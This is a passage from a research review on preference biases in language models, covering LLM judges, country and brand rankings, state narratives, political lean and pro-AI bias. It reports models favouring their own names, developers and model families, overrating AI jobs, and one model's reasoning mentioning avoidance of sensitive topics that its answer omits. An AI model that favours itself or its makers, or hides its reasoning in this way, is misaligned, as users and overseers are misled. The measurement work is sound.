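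| Urdu | +10.7 | +10.7 | +0.4 | 58% | 58% |
| Yoruba | −1.7 | +2.2 | −5.0 | 65% | 44% |
| Average | +6.1 | +6.8 | −0.7 | 61% | 57% |

The four proprietary judges and the five larger open-weight ones favour longer answers to almost the same extent, but the differences within each group are much greater. Among the proprietary judges, the excess ranges from 2.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3 for GPT-4o mini, and among the larger open-weight ones, from 2.2 for Qwen3 32B to 9.9 for Llama 3.3 70B.

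The low figures for the small judges probably reflect noise more than a preference for shorter answers. In Hindi, people chose the longer answer 77% of the time, so a judge that picked at random would have an excess preference of about −27 points. Random choices, like a strong order effect, look like a bias against anything that people clearly prefer.

The gap between proprietary and open-weight judges in agreement with people was largest in Yoruba, where the proprietary judges led by 21 points. Missing answers explain part of this gap. Qwen3 32B gave a usable verdict only 73.5% of the time and Qwen2.5 72B only 57.3%, while all four proprietary judges gave one at least 99.5% of the time. In English, the larger open-weight judges did better on average because GPT-4o mini lowered the proprietary average by matching people on only 28% of verdicts.

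Much of the disagreement came from ties. Annotators called 72.4% of the truthfulness comparisons and 94.6% of the safety comparisons ties, while model judges named a winner far more often. Always giving the most common human label for each language and criterion would match 66.0% of the human labels, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro matched more, at 68.8%. When annotators called a tie and a judge named a winner, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

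### Preference for model-written text

Laurito and colleagues borrowed their design from research on hiring discrimination, in which employers receive applications that differ only in a sign of the applicant's identity. They collected 109 product descriptions and 100 scientific abstracts written by people. For each product, GPT-4 reduced the human description to a list of features, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a new description from that list. For each paper, one of the same two models wrote a new abstract from the full text. The researchers then gave eight models the human and model versions in both orders.

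The models chose which product to recommend or which paper to include in a literature review. They were not asked which text was better. Seven of the eight models recommended the product with GPT-4's description 79% to 96% of the time, while people preferred that description 28% of the time. The smallest model, Qwen1.5 4B, chose almost at random.

The same seven models chose GPT-4's abstracts 70% to 82% of the time, but people also chose them 60% of the time. Laurito and colleagues considered the evidence of bias inconclusive for papers because GPT-4 may simply have written better abstracts. They used research assistants as the human raters and describe this baseline as preliminary.

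A larger version of the study, published in 2025, added 250 film summaries. It used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B both to write the texts and to choose between them. All five models again preferred GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

Because the same five models wrote and chose, the data can also show whether each one favours its own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the published counts, which cover 21,828 valid choices. For each kind of text, they form a table of five writers by five choosers. Each cell *y*ᵢⱼ is the share of choices in which model *j* picked the text by model *i* over the human text. Żatuchin fitted

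*y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + γ[*i* = *j*] + *e*ᵢⱼ.

Here μ is the overall level, *a*ᵢ is the models' shared preference for writer *i*'s text, *b*ⱼ is chooser *j*'s general preference for model-written text, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the remaining error. γ applies only when a model judges its own text, so it measures the **own-model premium**. In a complete table, γ equals the average of the five own-text cells minus the average of the other twenty. For products, that is 0.788 − 0.775 = 0.013.

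The premium was −0.010 for abstracts, 0.054 for films and 0.019 for all three kinds of text together (95% interval −0.008 to 0.046). To test it, Żatuchin changed which chooser counted as each writer's own model. There are 120 ways to assign the five choosers, and 17 of them gave a premium at least as large as the real one. In simulations, the design detected a premium of 0.05 about 97% of the time, so a large effect is unlikely in these models, but the test could have missed one of two or three percentage points.

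A regression on the individual choices put the combined premium almost four standard errors above zero. This overstated the evidence, because the variance across cells was about four times what random sampling of the choices would produce.

Żatuchin declares a commercial interest, since he runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. Whether models share one taste or each prefer their own text affects that business. The counts used in the calculation are public, so others can check it.

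### Do judges favour their own family?

Mikhailov and colleagues did find such a preference in most of the cases they tested. They paired judges with related models that had written some of the answers, then subtracted the human rate and the excess preference of six control judges from the judges' own rate. The last column of the table compares the related model's answers with those of the four other models that answered the same questions.

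| Judge | Writer | Family-specific excess, in points (95% interval) | Average length of the writer's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4 | +11.0 (8.8 to 13.4) | Shortest |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | +10.0 (8.4 to 11.5) | Longest |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7.6 (5.3 to 10.1) | Among the shortest |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3 Opus | +6.3 (5.0 to 7.7) | Second shortest |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3 70B | +6.2 (4.5 to 8.0) | Longest |
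| GPT-5 | GPT-4o mini | +5.3 (3.9 to 6.7) | Longest |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3 70B | +5.3 (3.7 to 7.0) | Longest |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | +5.3 (3.0 to 8.0) | Intermediate |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 70B | +5.2 (2.6 to 7.8) | Longest |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | −1.3 (−4.1 to 1.2) | Intermediate |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | −3.2 (−5.6 to −1.1) | Intermediate |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4 | −7.0 (−8.7 to −5.2) | Shortest |

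Length could explain several of these results. GPT-4o mini preferred long answers more strongly than any other judge did. It favoured its own answers, which were the longest in all six languages it wrote in, and disfavoured GPT-4's, which were the shortest in English. GPT-5 was the only judge that chose longer English answers less often than people did, and it strongly favoured those short GPT-4 answers.

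Length is a poor explanation for Claude Sonnet 4's preference for answers from other Claude models, because those answers were relatively short and it favoured longer answers more than people did. This is the best evidence of family preference in the table, although it comes from one judge. The Llama results don't form a consistent family pattern, since all three Llama judges favoured Llama 3 70B but only the smallest favoured Llama 3.3 70B. All the open-weight judges in the table are Llama models, so the effect of open weights can't be separated from that of the Llama family.

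The controls may also have raised or lowered the figures. Two of the six, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4 mini, agreed poorly with people and often gave no usable verdict. As in the earlier example, noisy controls can make a related judge look biased when it is only recognising good answers. The intervals don't reflect this uncertainty, because they come from resampling the questions while keeping the same judges.

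Burkert and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They compared each judge's score with the average of the other two judges' scores for the same translation. A judge scored translations by its own developer's models 0.025 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5, and most of the effect came from Google's judge. When the judge had produced the translation itself, the difference was 0.035. Because the baseline is other models' scores, this comparison can't detect a preference that all three judges share.

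The task may explain much of the difference between these results. A judge checking whether a translation kept its meaning can compare it with the original, which leaves less room for preference. In *PRIMEAPE*, the family-specific excess averaged 5.7 points for overall quality and 5.3 for naturalness, but only 1.7 for safety. The choices also differed. Every comparison in Żatuchin's data was between a model's text and a person's, so a judge could favour model-written text in general without distinguishing its own from other models'. That general preference could not determine the choice in *PRIMEAPE*, where models wrote all the answers.

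Without a human baseline or other measure of correctness, differences in quality can look like self-preference. A strong model may pick its own answers 70% of the time because they are better 70% of the time. Żatuchin reports that Chen, Wei and colleagues found that, on tasks with checkable solutions, strong judges mostly favoured their own answers because those answers were right. Differences in quality can also hide self-preference. If people choose a weak model's answers 35% of the time and the model chooses them 50% of the time, it looks neutral but has an excess preference of 15 percentage points.

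Discarding ties can also hide a judge's bias toward its own model family. Suppose people call 60 of 100 pairs ties, and prefer the judge's family in 20 of the rest and its rivals in the other 20. The judge agrees with them on those 40 pairs but picks its own family in 45 of the 60 ties. If the researcher discards the ties, people and the judge both choose the judge's family 50% of the time, and the bias disappears. If each human tie counts as half a choice for each side, the human rate is still 50%, but the judge's rate is (20 + 45)/100 = 65%, an excess of 15 points.

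The opposite error occurs when the judge declares many ties. If it calls 80 of 100 pairs ties and picks its own family in 14 of the other 20, its rate is 70% when ties are excluded but only 54% when each tie counts as half a win. Researchers should report the tie rates of both people and judges, and calculate the excess with and without ties.

In another study that Żatuchin reviews, Yang and colleagues tested 20 judges on pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers and nine disfavoured them. Awuni and colleagues tested four open-weight families without letting any judge score its own output, and judges still favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Language models therefore don't all favour their own answers, but some judges seem to favour related models by several points.

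### Biases that judges share

Judges from several developers, both proprietary and open-weight, prefer longer answers and model-written text. All nine of the larger judges in *PRIMEAPE* favoured longer answers more than people did. The evidence on agreeableness and vagueness is also consistent across developers, but that study used only proprietary models from 2025 or earlier as judges.

Judges also share many of their errors. Mikhailov and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The five best judges had an average kappa of 0.46 with each other but only 0.28 with people. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and people gave a different one. In most of those cases, the judges picked a winner where people saw a tie.

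Across all twelve judges, pairs from the same model family agreed about as much as other pairs, with an average kappa of 0.30 compared with 0.29. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which had a kappa of 0.64. A model's family is therefore a weak predictor of most of its verdicts, though it may sometimes affect how the model treats answers from related models.

Combining judges has limited benefits because a mixed panel dilutes a preference that only one model family has but keeps the preferences that all its members share. Averaging over three developers' models reduced the already small same-developer effect in *M-GATE* to about 0.01 points. But a majority vote of the five best judges in *PRIMEAPE* agreed with people slightly less than Gemini 2.5 Pro did alone.

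Asking judges to explain their verdicts doesn't reliably expose these errors either. Mikhailov and colleagues showed human readers the judges' reasons without the answers and asked which verdict each reason supported. When the judge had disagreed with the human label, readers said that 87% of the reasons supported the judge's verdict and only 2% supported the human one.

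## Patterns by model family in choices about countries, companies and lives

Few studies of choices about countries, companies or political parties have collected a human baseline. Most measure how far a model departs from indifference, or compare one model with another. Studies of moral dilemmas are the main exception.

### Rankings of countries and cities

The largest audit of this kind covers only one model. In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) sent 20.3 million questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini between March and May 2025. They wrote 311 comparisons for countries, states, cities and neighbourhoods, such as which country is safer, has better bread or has smarter people. Each question named two places, and the model had to reply with one of them. Asking about every pair of 197 countries in both orders took 197 × 196 = 38,612 questions per comparison.

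A country gained a point if the model chose it in both orders and lost a point if the model rejected it in both. It got no points if the two answers conflicted or the model refused. Scores could range from −196 to 196. This rule stops order effects from counting as preferences, but it hides how firm a ranking is. A country with 20 wins and 176 ties gets the same score as one with 108 wins and 88 losses. About 16% of the comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal. These were most common for insulting traits, such as stupidity and ugliness, and least common for traits of whole societies, such as safety and political stability.

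Countries in the Global North (roughly, the world's richer countries) tended to rank higher. For "smarter" people, the top group included every high-income country and some emerging economies, such as China and India. Most African countries were in the bottom group, and Chad came last. France ranked first for both bread and artistic people, while much of Africa and the Arabian Peninsula ranked low on both.

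Kerche and colleagues attribute this to training text mostly from English-language and Northern sources. They couldn't test that explanation because OpenAI doesn't publish the model's training data. They also had no human answers for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether the model exaggerates common stereotypes or repeats them at their usual strength. The result may not hold for other GPT models. GPT-4o differed from the smaller model in only about 3% of choices, but that check covered a single question, which country is more LGBTQ+ friendly.

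*Never tell an AI you're from Naples* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) applied the same scoring rule to European cities in a smaller test of four open-weight models. The models were Google's Gemma 3, one from the French company Mistral, and two from public projects, France's Lucie and Poland's PLLuM. All four placed Stockholm and Vienna at or near the top for intelligence, and Naples, Marseille and Sofia near the bottom. Correlations between the models' results ranged from 0.47 to 0.77.

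But some of this agreement may have little to do with intelligence. Kayser-Bril also asked which cities were the "most stupid", and only Gemma's ranking was negatively correlated with its own ranking for intelligence. Lucie and PLLuM put Stockholm or Vienna at the top of almost any list, including one for a made-up adjective, so their rankings probably reflect a general tendency to pick certain names. Asking the opposite question and a meaningless one is an easy way to detect this, and any study that ranks countries should do both. Trhlik and colleagues also found that the surrounding task often changed models' choices between countries.

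### Choosing who receives help

A model that ranks rich countries highly won't necessarily favour people who live there. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) told five models to act as a professor who could share a paywalled article, a private dataset or a CV with only one of two people. One person came from one of 32 countries in the Global North and the other from one of 80 in the Global South. The requests otherwise matched, and both people had the same academic rank. In a pilot without the one-person limit, every model had approved every request.

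The full design had 307,200 prompts. The table shows how often each model chose the person from the Global South. The first two columns of figures are medians over the 12 combinations of resource and academic rank, and the last is the mean over both orders.

| Model | Northern person listed first | Southern person listed first | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0% | 92.0% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5% | 92.3% | 80.5% |
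| GPT-4o | 68.2% | 81.0% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 51.9% | 30.2% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 2.3% | 20.4% | 14.9% |

Llama had a strong order effect, but order alone can't explain its choices. It picked the Northern person in 95% of prompts that listed that person first, but picked the Southern person in only 55% of prompts that listed the Southern person first. The two rates would have been about equal if it had followed only position. Claude refused to choose in 3.3% of prompts, often with the explanation that a choice based on nationality would be discrimination. Counting those refusals as choices against the Southern person would lower its mean rate of choosing that person only to 78.2%.

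The three larger models seem to have responded to poverty more than to region. They chose people from countries such as Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda in nearly every comparison, but GPT chose people from Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait in only 24% to 31%. To separate the two explanations, AlDahoul and colleagues fitted

ln(P / (1 − P)) = *a* + *b* log₁₀(GDP of Southern country / GDP of Northern country) + *c* × order,

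where *P* is the probability of choosing the Southern person and GDP is per person. When the two incomes are equal, the logarithm is zero, so *a* gives the preference that income doesn't explain. In the larger models this remaining preference for the South was weak or absent, while Gemma and Llama favoured the North regardless of income. The estimate depends heavily on the few wealthy countries that the study's classification places in the South, since most other pairs have very unequal incomes.

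These results don't necessarily conflict with the rankings from GPT-4o mini. A model can associate rich countries with talent and still give a scarce resource to someone from a poor country. A claim that a model "favours the Global North" therefore needs to include what the model was choosing.

There is no matching human baseline either. AlDahoul and colleagues took the idea from an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, who emailed real researchers. Those researchers were less likely to send articles to people with Nigerian or Pakistani names than to people with German names. The larger models did the opposite, but the researchers could answer every email and didn't have to choose between two people.

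### Does the developer's country predict the bias?

The studies of cities and academic requests give reasons to doubt that models favour their home countries. PLLuM, a Polish model, didn't favour Warsaw, and neither French model favoured Paris or Marseille. All five models in the academic test came from American developers, but their preferences went in opposite directions. Google's two models, Gemini and Gemma, were at opposite ends of the table.

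*Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim more directly. GPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral rated six world leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable) on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment. Overall, all four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelensky above the midpoint, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump below it. All but DeepSeek also rated Xi Jinping below it.

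Whether DeepSeek's ratings show home favouritism depends on the comparison. It rated Xi significantly higher than the other models did, but it consistently rated Macron higher than Xi. It also rated Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. Chang and colleagues use "relative bias" for comparisons between models and "absolute bias" for comparisons within one model. Without a human baseline, DeepSeek's relative bias towards Xi could mean that it is unusually favourable to him, that the other models are unusually critical of him, or both.

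The other models don't show a home effect. Mistral didn't rate Macron higher than the other models did, and the American models rated one American president well and another badly. Grok rated Zelensky highly even though Elon Musk, who runs its developer, had criticised him. But ratings of Xi and China did rise when the questions were in Chinese.

For *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026), Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in March 2025 to recommend brands and places. They used 207 questions on each of ten topics, written for different kinds of customer, such as people on a budget or interested in new technology. They then used GPT-4o to extract the first five recommendations from each reply.

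For eight topics, they compared how often American and Asian options appeared by averaging ln((*n*(US) + 0.5) / (*n*(Asia) + 0.5)) over the kinds of customer. Raising *e* to this average gives a ratio, where 2 means that American options appeared about twice as often as Asian ones.

| Topic | Gemini | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 4.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Hotel chains | 13 | 11 | 6.4 |
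| Laptops | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Running shoes | 6.8 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| Smartphones | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Telecom services | 36 | 140 | 23 |
| Universities | 42 | 143 | 140 |
| Weekend getaway cities | 47 | 15 | 1.4 |

Rienecker and colleagues describe DeepSeek as more balanced than the two American models. When the models chose between the United States and Asia, most of DeepSeek's difference from Gemini came from weekend getaways. Across the other seven topics, the geometric mean of the ratios is 6.7 for Gemini, 9.2 for GPT and 6.8 for DeepSeek. When the alternative was Europe, DeepSeek did lean less towards the United States, and it preferred European cities for weekend getaways. None of these results shows DeepSeek favouring China. Its most frequent laptop recommendation was Dell, an American company, while Gemini's was Lenovo, a Chinese one.

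The very large ratios are imprecise. If American options appear 100 times and Asian options never do, the formula gives a ratio of 201, but a single Asian option would reduce it to 67. The study also dropped any option that appeared in fewer than 5% of replies, so if a model spread its Asian recommendations over many universities, most of them could be left out of the count.

Equal treatment of regions isn't an obvious standard either, because Europe has few large laptop makers. Rienecker and colleagues therefore checked some topics against outside data. Four of the ten best-selling running-shoe brands were American, three European and three Asian, so a ratio of 7 to 9 exceeds the American share of the market. Their comparison for getaways is weaker because it used the cities that international travellers visit most, whereas people often take weekend trips close to home. All the questions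 were in English, which may have led all three models to answer as if for an American customer.

### State narratives in Chinese models

A developer's country predicts a model's answers better on topics that the country's government censors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, named censorship as a risk in its first evaluation of DeepSeek. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models in that evaluation.

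In December 2025, CAISI published scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The score is the average share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that a model's answers agree with. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% in Chinese but 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. In Chinese, it scored about the same as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had added questions since its first evaluation, so the scores in the two reports aren't comparable.

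CAISI measured agreement only with the Chinese government's narratives, so an American model could repeat the US government's positions just as often without affecting its score. The test can show that Chinese models follow Chinese official positions more closely than American models do, but not that only Chinese models have this kind of bias. CAISI's more recent assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in July (NIST, 2026), lists capabilities, security and safeguards as its subjects, but not state narratives.

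European assessments found similar problems on topics outside China's domestic politics. The think tank CEPA cites a report in which Estonia's foreign intelligence service said that DeepSeek left out important information about Estonian security and added Chinese propaganda. In an example from Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*, DeepSeek answered a question about the atrocities in Bucha, Ukraine, with a vague reference to international concern and a claim that China had consistently supported peace. These reports also come from institutions with a stake in the subject, and single examples don't show how often such answers occur.

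When Chang and colleagues asked DeepSeek to rate Xi, its written reasoning routinely mentioned avoiding sensitive topics such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, but its final answer didn't. This may be a sign of deliberate restriction. Developers who build on a model can also change these answers. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model derived from it answered that there was.

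The evidence supports only the narrower claim that Chinese models are more likely than others to follow Beijing's position on politically sensitive questions, especially when asked in Chinese. Users can't predict from a developer's location which country's people, cities or products its model will favour.

### Companies and named models

Models can show a strong preference for their own names. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, had models write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word in a list of good and bad words. A score of 50% means no preference, and 100% means the model always paired its own name with good words and its rival's with bad ones. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all scored between 87% and 98% when used through their public websites.

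GPT-4o's preference disappeared when Lehr and colleagues used OpenAI's API. They suspected this was because the model no longer had a system prompt with its name, so they added a line that supplied it. They then replaced the name in that line with a rival's.

| What GPT-4o received | GPT over Claude | GPT over Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Public website | 90.1% | 98.4% |
| Programming interface, no name supplied | 51.3% | 52.7% |
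| A line saying it was ChatGPT | 91.2% | 94.3% |
| A line saying it was the rival | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The preference followed the name in the prompt, whether or not it was correct. It even appeared for Kingo, a model that Lehr and colleagues had made up. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave similar results, except that the false name removed its preference for Gemini over GPT but did not reverse it. In tests, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral also preferred their own names, and a false name weakened or reversed this preference. This is one of the most widely shared patterns in the research, but it depends on a line of text that a user of an open-weight model can change or leave out.

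Telling a model "You are not ChatGPT" often strengthened its preference for the rival, so mentioning a name wasn't enough to produce the effect. The models might still have been playing the role the prompt gave them. Lehr and colleagues tried to rule this out by also telling the models to be neutral, and Gemini's preference didn't change. That isn't conclusive, since a model might put an assigned identity ahead of the instruction to be neutral.

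The study's effect sizes aren't comparable with those from human experiments, because repeated runs of one model vary much less than answers from different people do. Cohen's *d* divides the distance from 50% by the standard deviation of the scores. For GPT-4o under Gemini's name, *d* was −37.5, which implies a standard deviation of only about 1.3 percentage points.

Lehr and colleagues report that models' preference for themselves extends to their developers and chief executives, and to evaluations of job candidates and AI technologies. Word association alone wouldn't show that a model recommends its developer's products to customers. A stronger test would have the model review the same piece of work several times, with only the supposed author's name changed. This test could also show whether models favour other models from the same country or with the same kind of licence, which word association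 between rival names doesn't show.

### Lives and moral dilemmas

The Moral Machine is an online experiment that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) turned the experiment's scenarios into text and gave them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 answered 10,000 scenarios and the others 50,000 each. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the study shows how to compare models with people on several preferences at once.

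Each scenario varied up to nine attributes, such as the number of people, their ages and whether they were crossing legally. For each attribute, Takemoto calculated the average marginal component effect, the measure that conjoint experiments use, and compared it with the published effect for human respondents.

Most of the models shared people's preference for saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but PaLM 2 slightly favoured smaller groups and Llama 2 was nearly neutral between humans and pets. GPT-4 usually had the same preferences as people, but stronger. All the models except Llama 2 favoured women over men more than people did.

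To summarise the comparison, Takemoto used the Euclidean distance between a model's nine effects, *m*ₖ, and the human ones, *h*ₖ:

*D* = √( Σ (*m*ₖ − *h*ₖ)² ).

The two GPT models were closest to people and PaLM 2 was furthest away. But the distance combines disagreements about direction with differences in strength. Suppose people's effects are 0.5 for saving humans over pets and 0.1 for saving women over men, and consider three models:

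| Model | Humans over pets | Women over men | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses the weaker preference | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.20 |
| Doubles both preferences | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.51 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |

The model that shares both human preferences is as far from people as the one that chooses at random, and further than the one that reverses a preference. The equality holds for any number of attributes, because doubling every human effect and setting every effect to zero both change each one by *h*ₖ. A study that reports the distance should therefore also report how many effects have the same sign as in people, and whether they are stronger or weaker.

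The distance also leaves out answers that weren't usable. Llama 2 7B made a clear choice in about 80% of scenarios, compared with 95% or more for the other models. Takemoto excluded the 13B version of Llama 2 because it almost never made a clear choice. When PaLM 2 saved the smaller group, it often falsely explained that fewer people would die. Its unusual preference could therefore come from misreading the scenarios, in which case its distance from people is weak evidence about its values.

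### Political leaning

Most of the 43 models tested in *Beyond partisan leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took left or centre-left positions on polarised topics such as abortion and immigration, regardless of where their developers were based. The models came from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East. They answered US survey questions from the American National Election Studies and the Pew Research Center, and weren't asked to play a character. Neither size nor openness strongly predicted a model's political leaning.

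Peng and colleagues scored the direction of a model's answers and their consistency, which they measured with entropy. Entropy is zero when every answer is the same and rises as the answers spread out. The score places a model between two political sides. It doesn't measure how far the model's preference exceeds the public's, even though the questions come from surveys of people.

Studies that compare models with political parties also find a lean to the left. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares how models would vote in parliament with how parties in several countries voted. The models were left-leaning or centrist and biased against right-wing conservative parties. In *Large Means Left* (2025), Exler, Schutera and colleagues used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German online tool that matches users with parties. They found a lean towards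 left-wing parties, although the results changed with the language of the questions.

*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) measured how positively models rated the sentiment of text about politicians. The largest models it tested from Qwen, a Chinese family, and Llama, an American one, showed a similar pattern. They gave more negative ratings than the smaller models for far-right and right-leaning politicians, but more positive ratings for those on the centre-right, centre-left and left. The tilt therefore isn't simply a preference for anything further left.

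Two of these studies found a stronger bias in larger models, which seems to conflict with the weak effect of size across 43 models. Differences between developers may hide an effect of size that is visible within one family. Larger models might also appear more biased only because they answer more consistently. Random answers would make a smaller model with the same bias look more moderate.

The format can also create an apparent political lean. Suppose left-wing parties support 60% of the statements in a questionnaire and right-wing parties support 40%. A model that agrees with every statement would match the left more often than the right, even if it had no political preference. Researchers can check for this by asking about each statement and its opposite. Results from surveys, voting records and sentiment agree, so one format is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but their scores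 use different units and don't give a common estimate of its size.

### Which patterns are shared

The table sorts these findings by how widely they hold.

| Pattern | How widely it holds | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Left or centre-left political lean | Most models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East | Measured against parties or partisan positions, not against the public |
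| Preference for the model's own name | All seven families tested | Depends on the name in the prompt |
| American options recommended more often than Asian ones | GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, on most topics | English questions only |
| Saving more people, and people over pets | Most of four models from 2023 | PaLM 2 and Llama 2 each depart from one of the two |
| Agreement with Chinese state narratives | Chinese models, to differing degrees | Much stronger in Chinese than in English for Kimi |
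| Higher ratings of Xi Jinping | DeepSeek, out of four models | Still rated Macron higher |
| Choosing the person from the poorer country | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but not Llama or Gemma | Size, training and access to weights all differ between the groups |
| Ranking cities by intelligence | Similar order in four open-weight models | Unstable: two models gave much the same order for almost any trait |
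| General preference for the developer's country | Not found | Few countries and languages tested |

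## Whether open-weight models differ from proprietary ones

Publishing a model's weights doesn't change them, so openness can't directly cause a preference bias. If open-weight and proprietary models have different biases, developers who publish weights may train their models differently, or the services that run proprietary models may add something, such as a system prompt or a filter.

The studies described so far don't suggest a consistent difference between open-weight and proprietary models. The larger open-weight judges in *PRIMEAPE* favoured longer answers about as much as the proprietary ones did. Openness was a weak predictor of political leaning across 43 models, and the open-weight Qwen 3.5 shared most of the proprietary models' preferences for particular numbers and names. In Hung's data, the profiles of the open-weight GLM-5.2 and the proprietary Gemini 3.1 Pro correlated at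 0.84. But none of these studies was designed mainly to compare the two groups.

### A test of whether models favour AI

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, examined whether models favour artificial intelligence as something to invest in, study or work on. The current version of the paper, from October 2026, covers seven open-weight and four proprietary models. It has three main tasks:

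- **Advice:** The models gave five recommendations in answer to each of 100 questions, such as "What are the top 5 fields to study right now?" Trabelsi and colleagues counted the lists that mentioned AI.
- **Salaries:** The models estimated the pay for 2,004 jobs from US visa applications. Half had AI-related titles, and the other half came from the same years, occupations, states, industries and wage levels. The models overestimated AI salaries by 11.0% on average and the others by 3.5%, a difference of 7.5 percentage points.
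- **Degrees:** The models estimated how many degrees and other awards a US college programme gave in a particular year. The ratio of predicted to actual awards was 28.5% higher for AI programmes than for similar computing programmes.

The next table shows each model's results. The averages weight all models equally, and the averages for degrees are geometric means of the ratios.

| Model | AI in the top five | Extra overestimate of AI salaries, in points | Extra overestimate of AI degrees |
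|---|---|---|---|
| **Proprietary** | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85% | 7.4 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82% | 4.6 | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79% | 8.0 | 92% |
| Grok 4.3 | 65% | 8.1 | 9% |
| Average | 77.8% | 7.0 | 27% |
| **Open-weight** | | | |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 5.8 | 22% |
| Qwen3 235B | 81% | 5.9 | 10% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 81% | 5.6 | 7% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 73% | 8.8 | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71% | 18.9 | 26% |
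| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 4.6 | 55% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 57% | 5.0 | 23% |
| Average | 73.7% | 7.8 | 29% |

The proprietary models recommended AI slightly more often, while the open-weight models overestimated AI salaries and degrees slightly more. These gaps are small compared with the differences within each group, and a single model can reverse or create them. Without DeepSeek, the open-weight average for salaries falls to 6.0 points, below the proprietary average. Without Claude, the proprietary average for degrees falls from 27% to 11%.

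Trabelsi and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, in which they swapped the titles within 495 pairs of jobs and kept all other details the same. Replacing a non-AI title with an AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.5% for the open-weight models and 9.5% for the proprietary ones. The AI jobs in these pairs actually paid only about 3% more, so both groups of models overestimated the value of the title by similar amounts.

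The first version of the paper, from January 2026, showed a much clearer gap between the four proprietary and 13 open-weight models it covered. AI appeared in 88.3% of the proprietary models' lists and 75.2% of the open-weight models' lists, and the salary effect was 10.3 points for proprietary models and 4.2 for open-weight ones. Two of the open-weight models, Qwen3-Next-80B and gpt-oss-20b, came close to the proprietary models, while the older Mixtral did not. This suggested that age or capability may have mattered more than whether the weights were open.

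In the revision, the gap in recommendations shrank from 13.1 points to 4.0, and the gap in salaries changed direction. Trabelsi and colleagues no longer claim a difference between open-weight and proprietary models. Besides testing a different set of models, they changed the system message, the salary data, the reasoning settings and how they accessed the models, so the new selection may not be the only cause. Still, a general effect of openness should have persisted despite these changes.

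The tasks also measure different things. The advice questions have no human baseline, and recommending AI in three lists out of four may be reasonable, especially when the question asks for the most promising options "right now". Nearly every list about studying or startups mentioned AI, so the models could differ noticeably only on investments and careers. The other two tasks compare estimates with recorded figures, which is a firmer standard. But an inflated salary estimate is an error of judgement and doesn't necessarily mean the model would choose the AI job over another.

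### Why the model is the unit of analysis

Trabelsi and colleagues collected 700 lists from open-weight models and 400 from proprietary ones. If each list counted as an independent observation, the gap of 4.0 points would have a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 9. Asking 100 times as many questions would cut the margin of error to half a point, so a gap of the same size would look conclusive.

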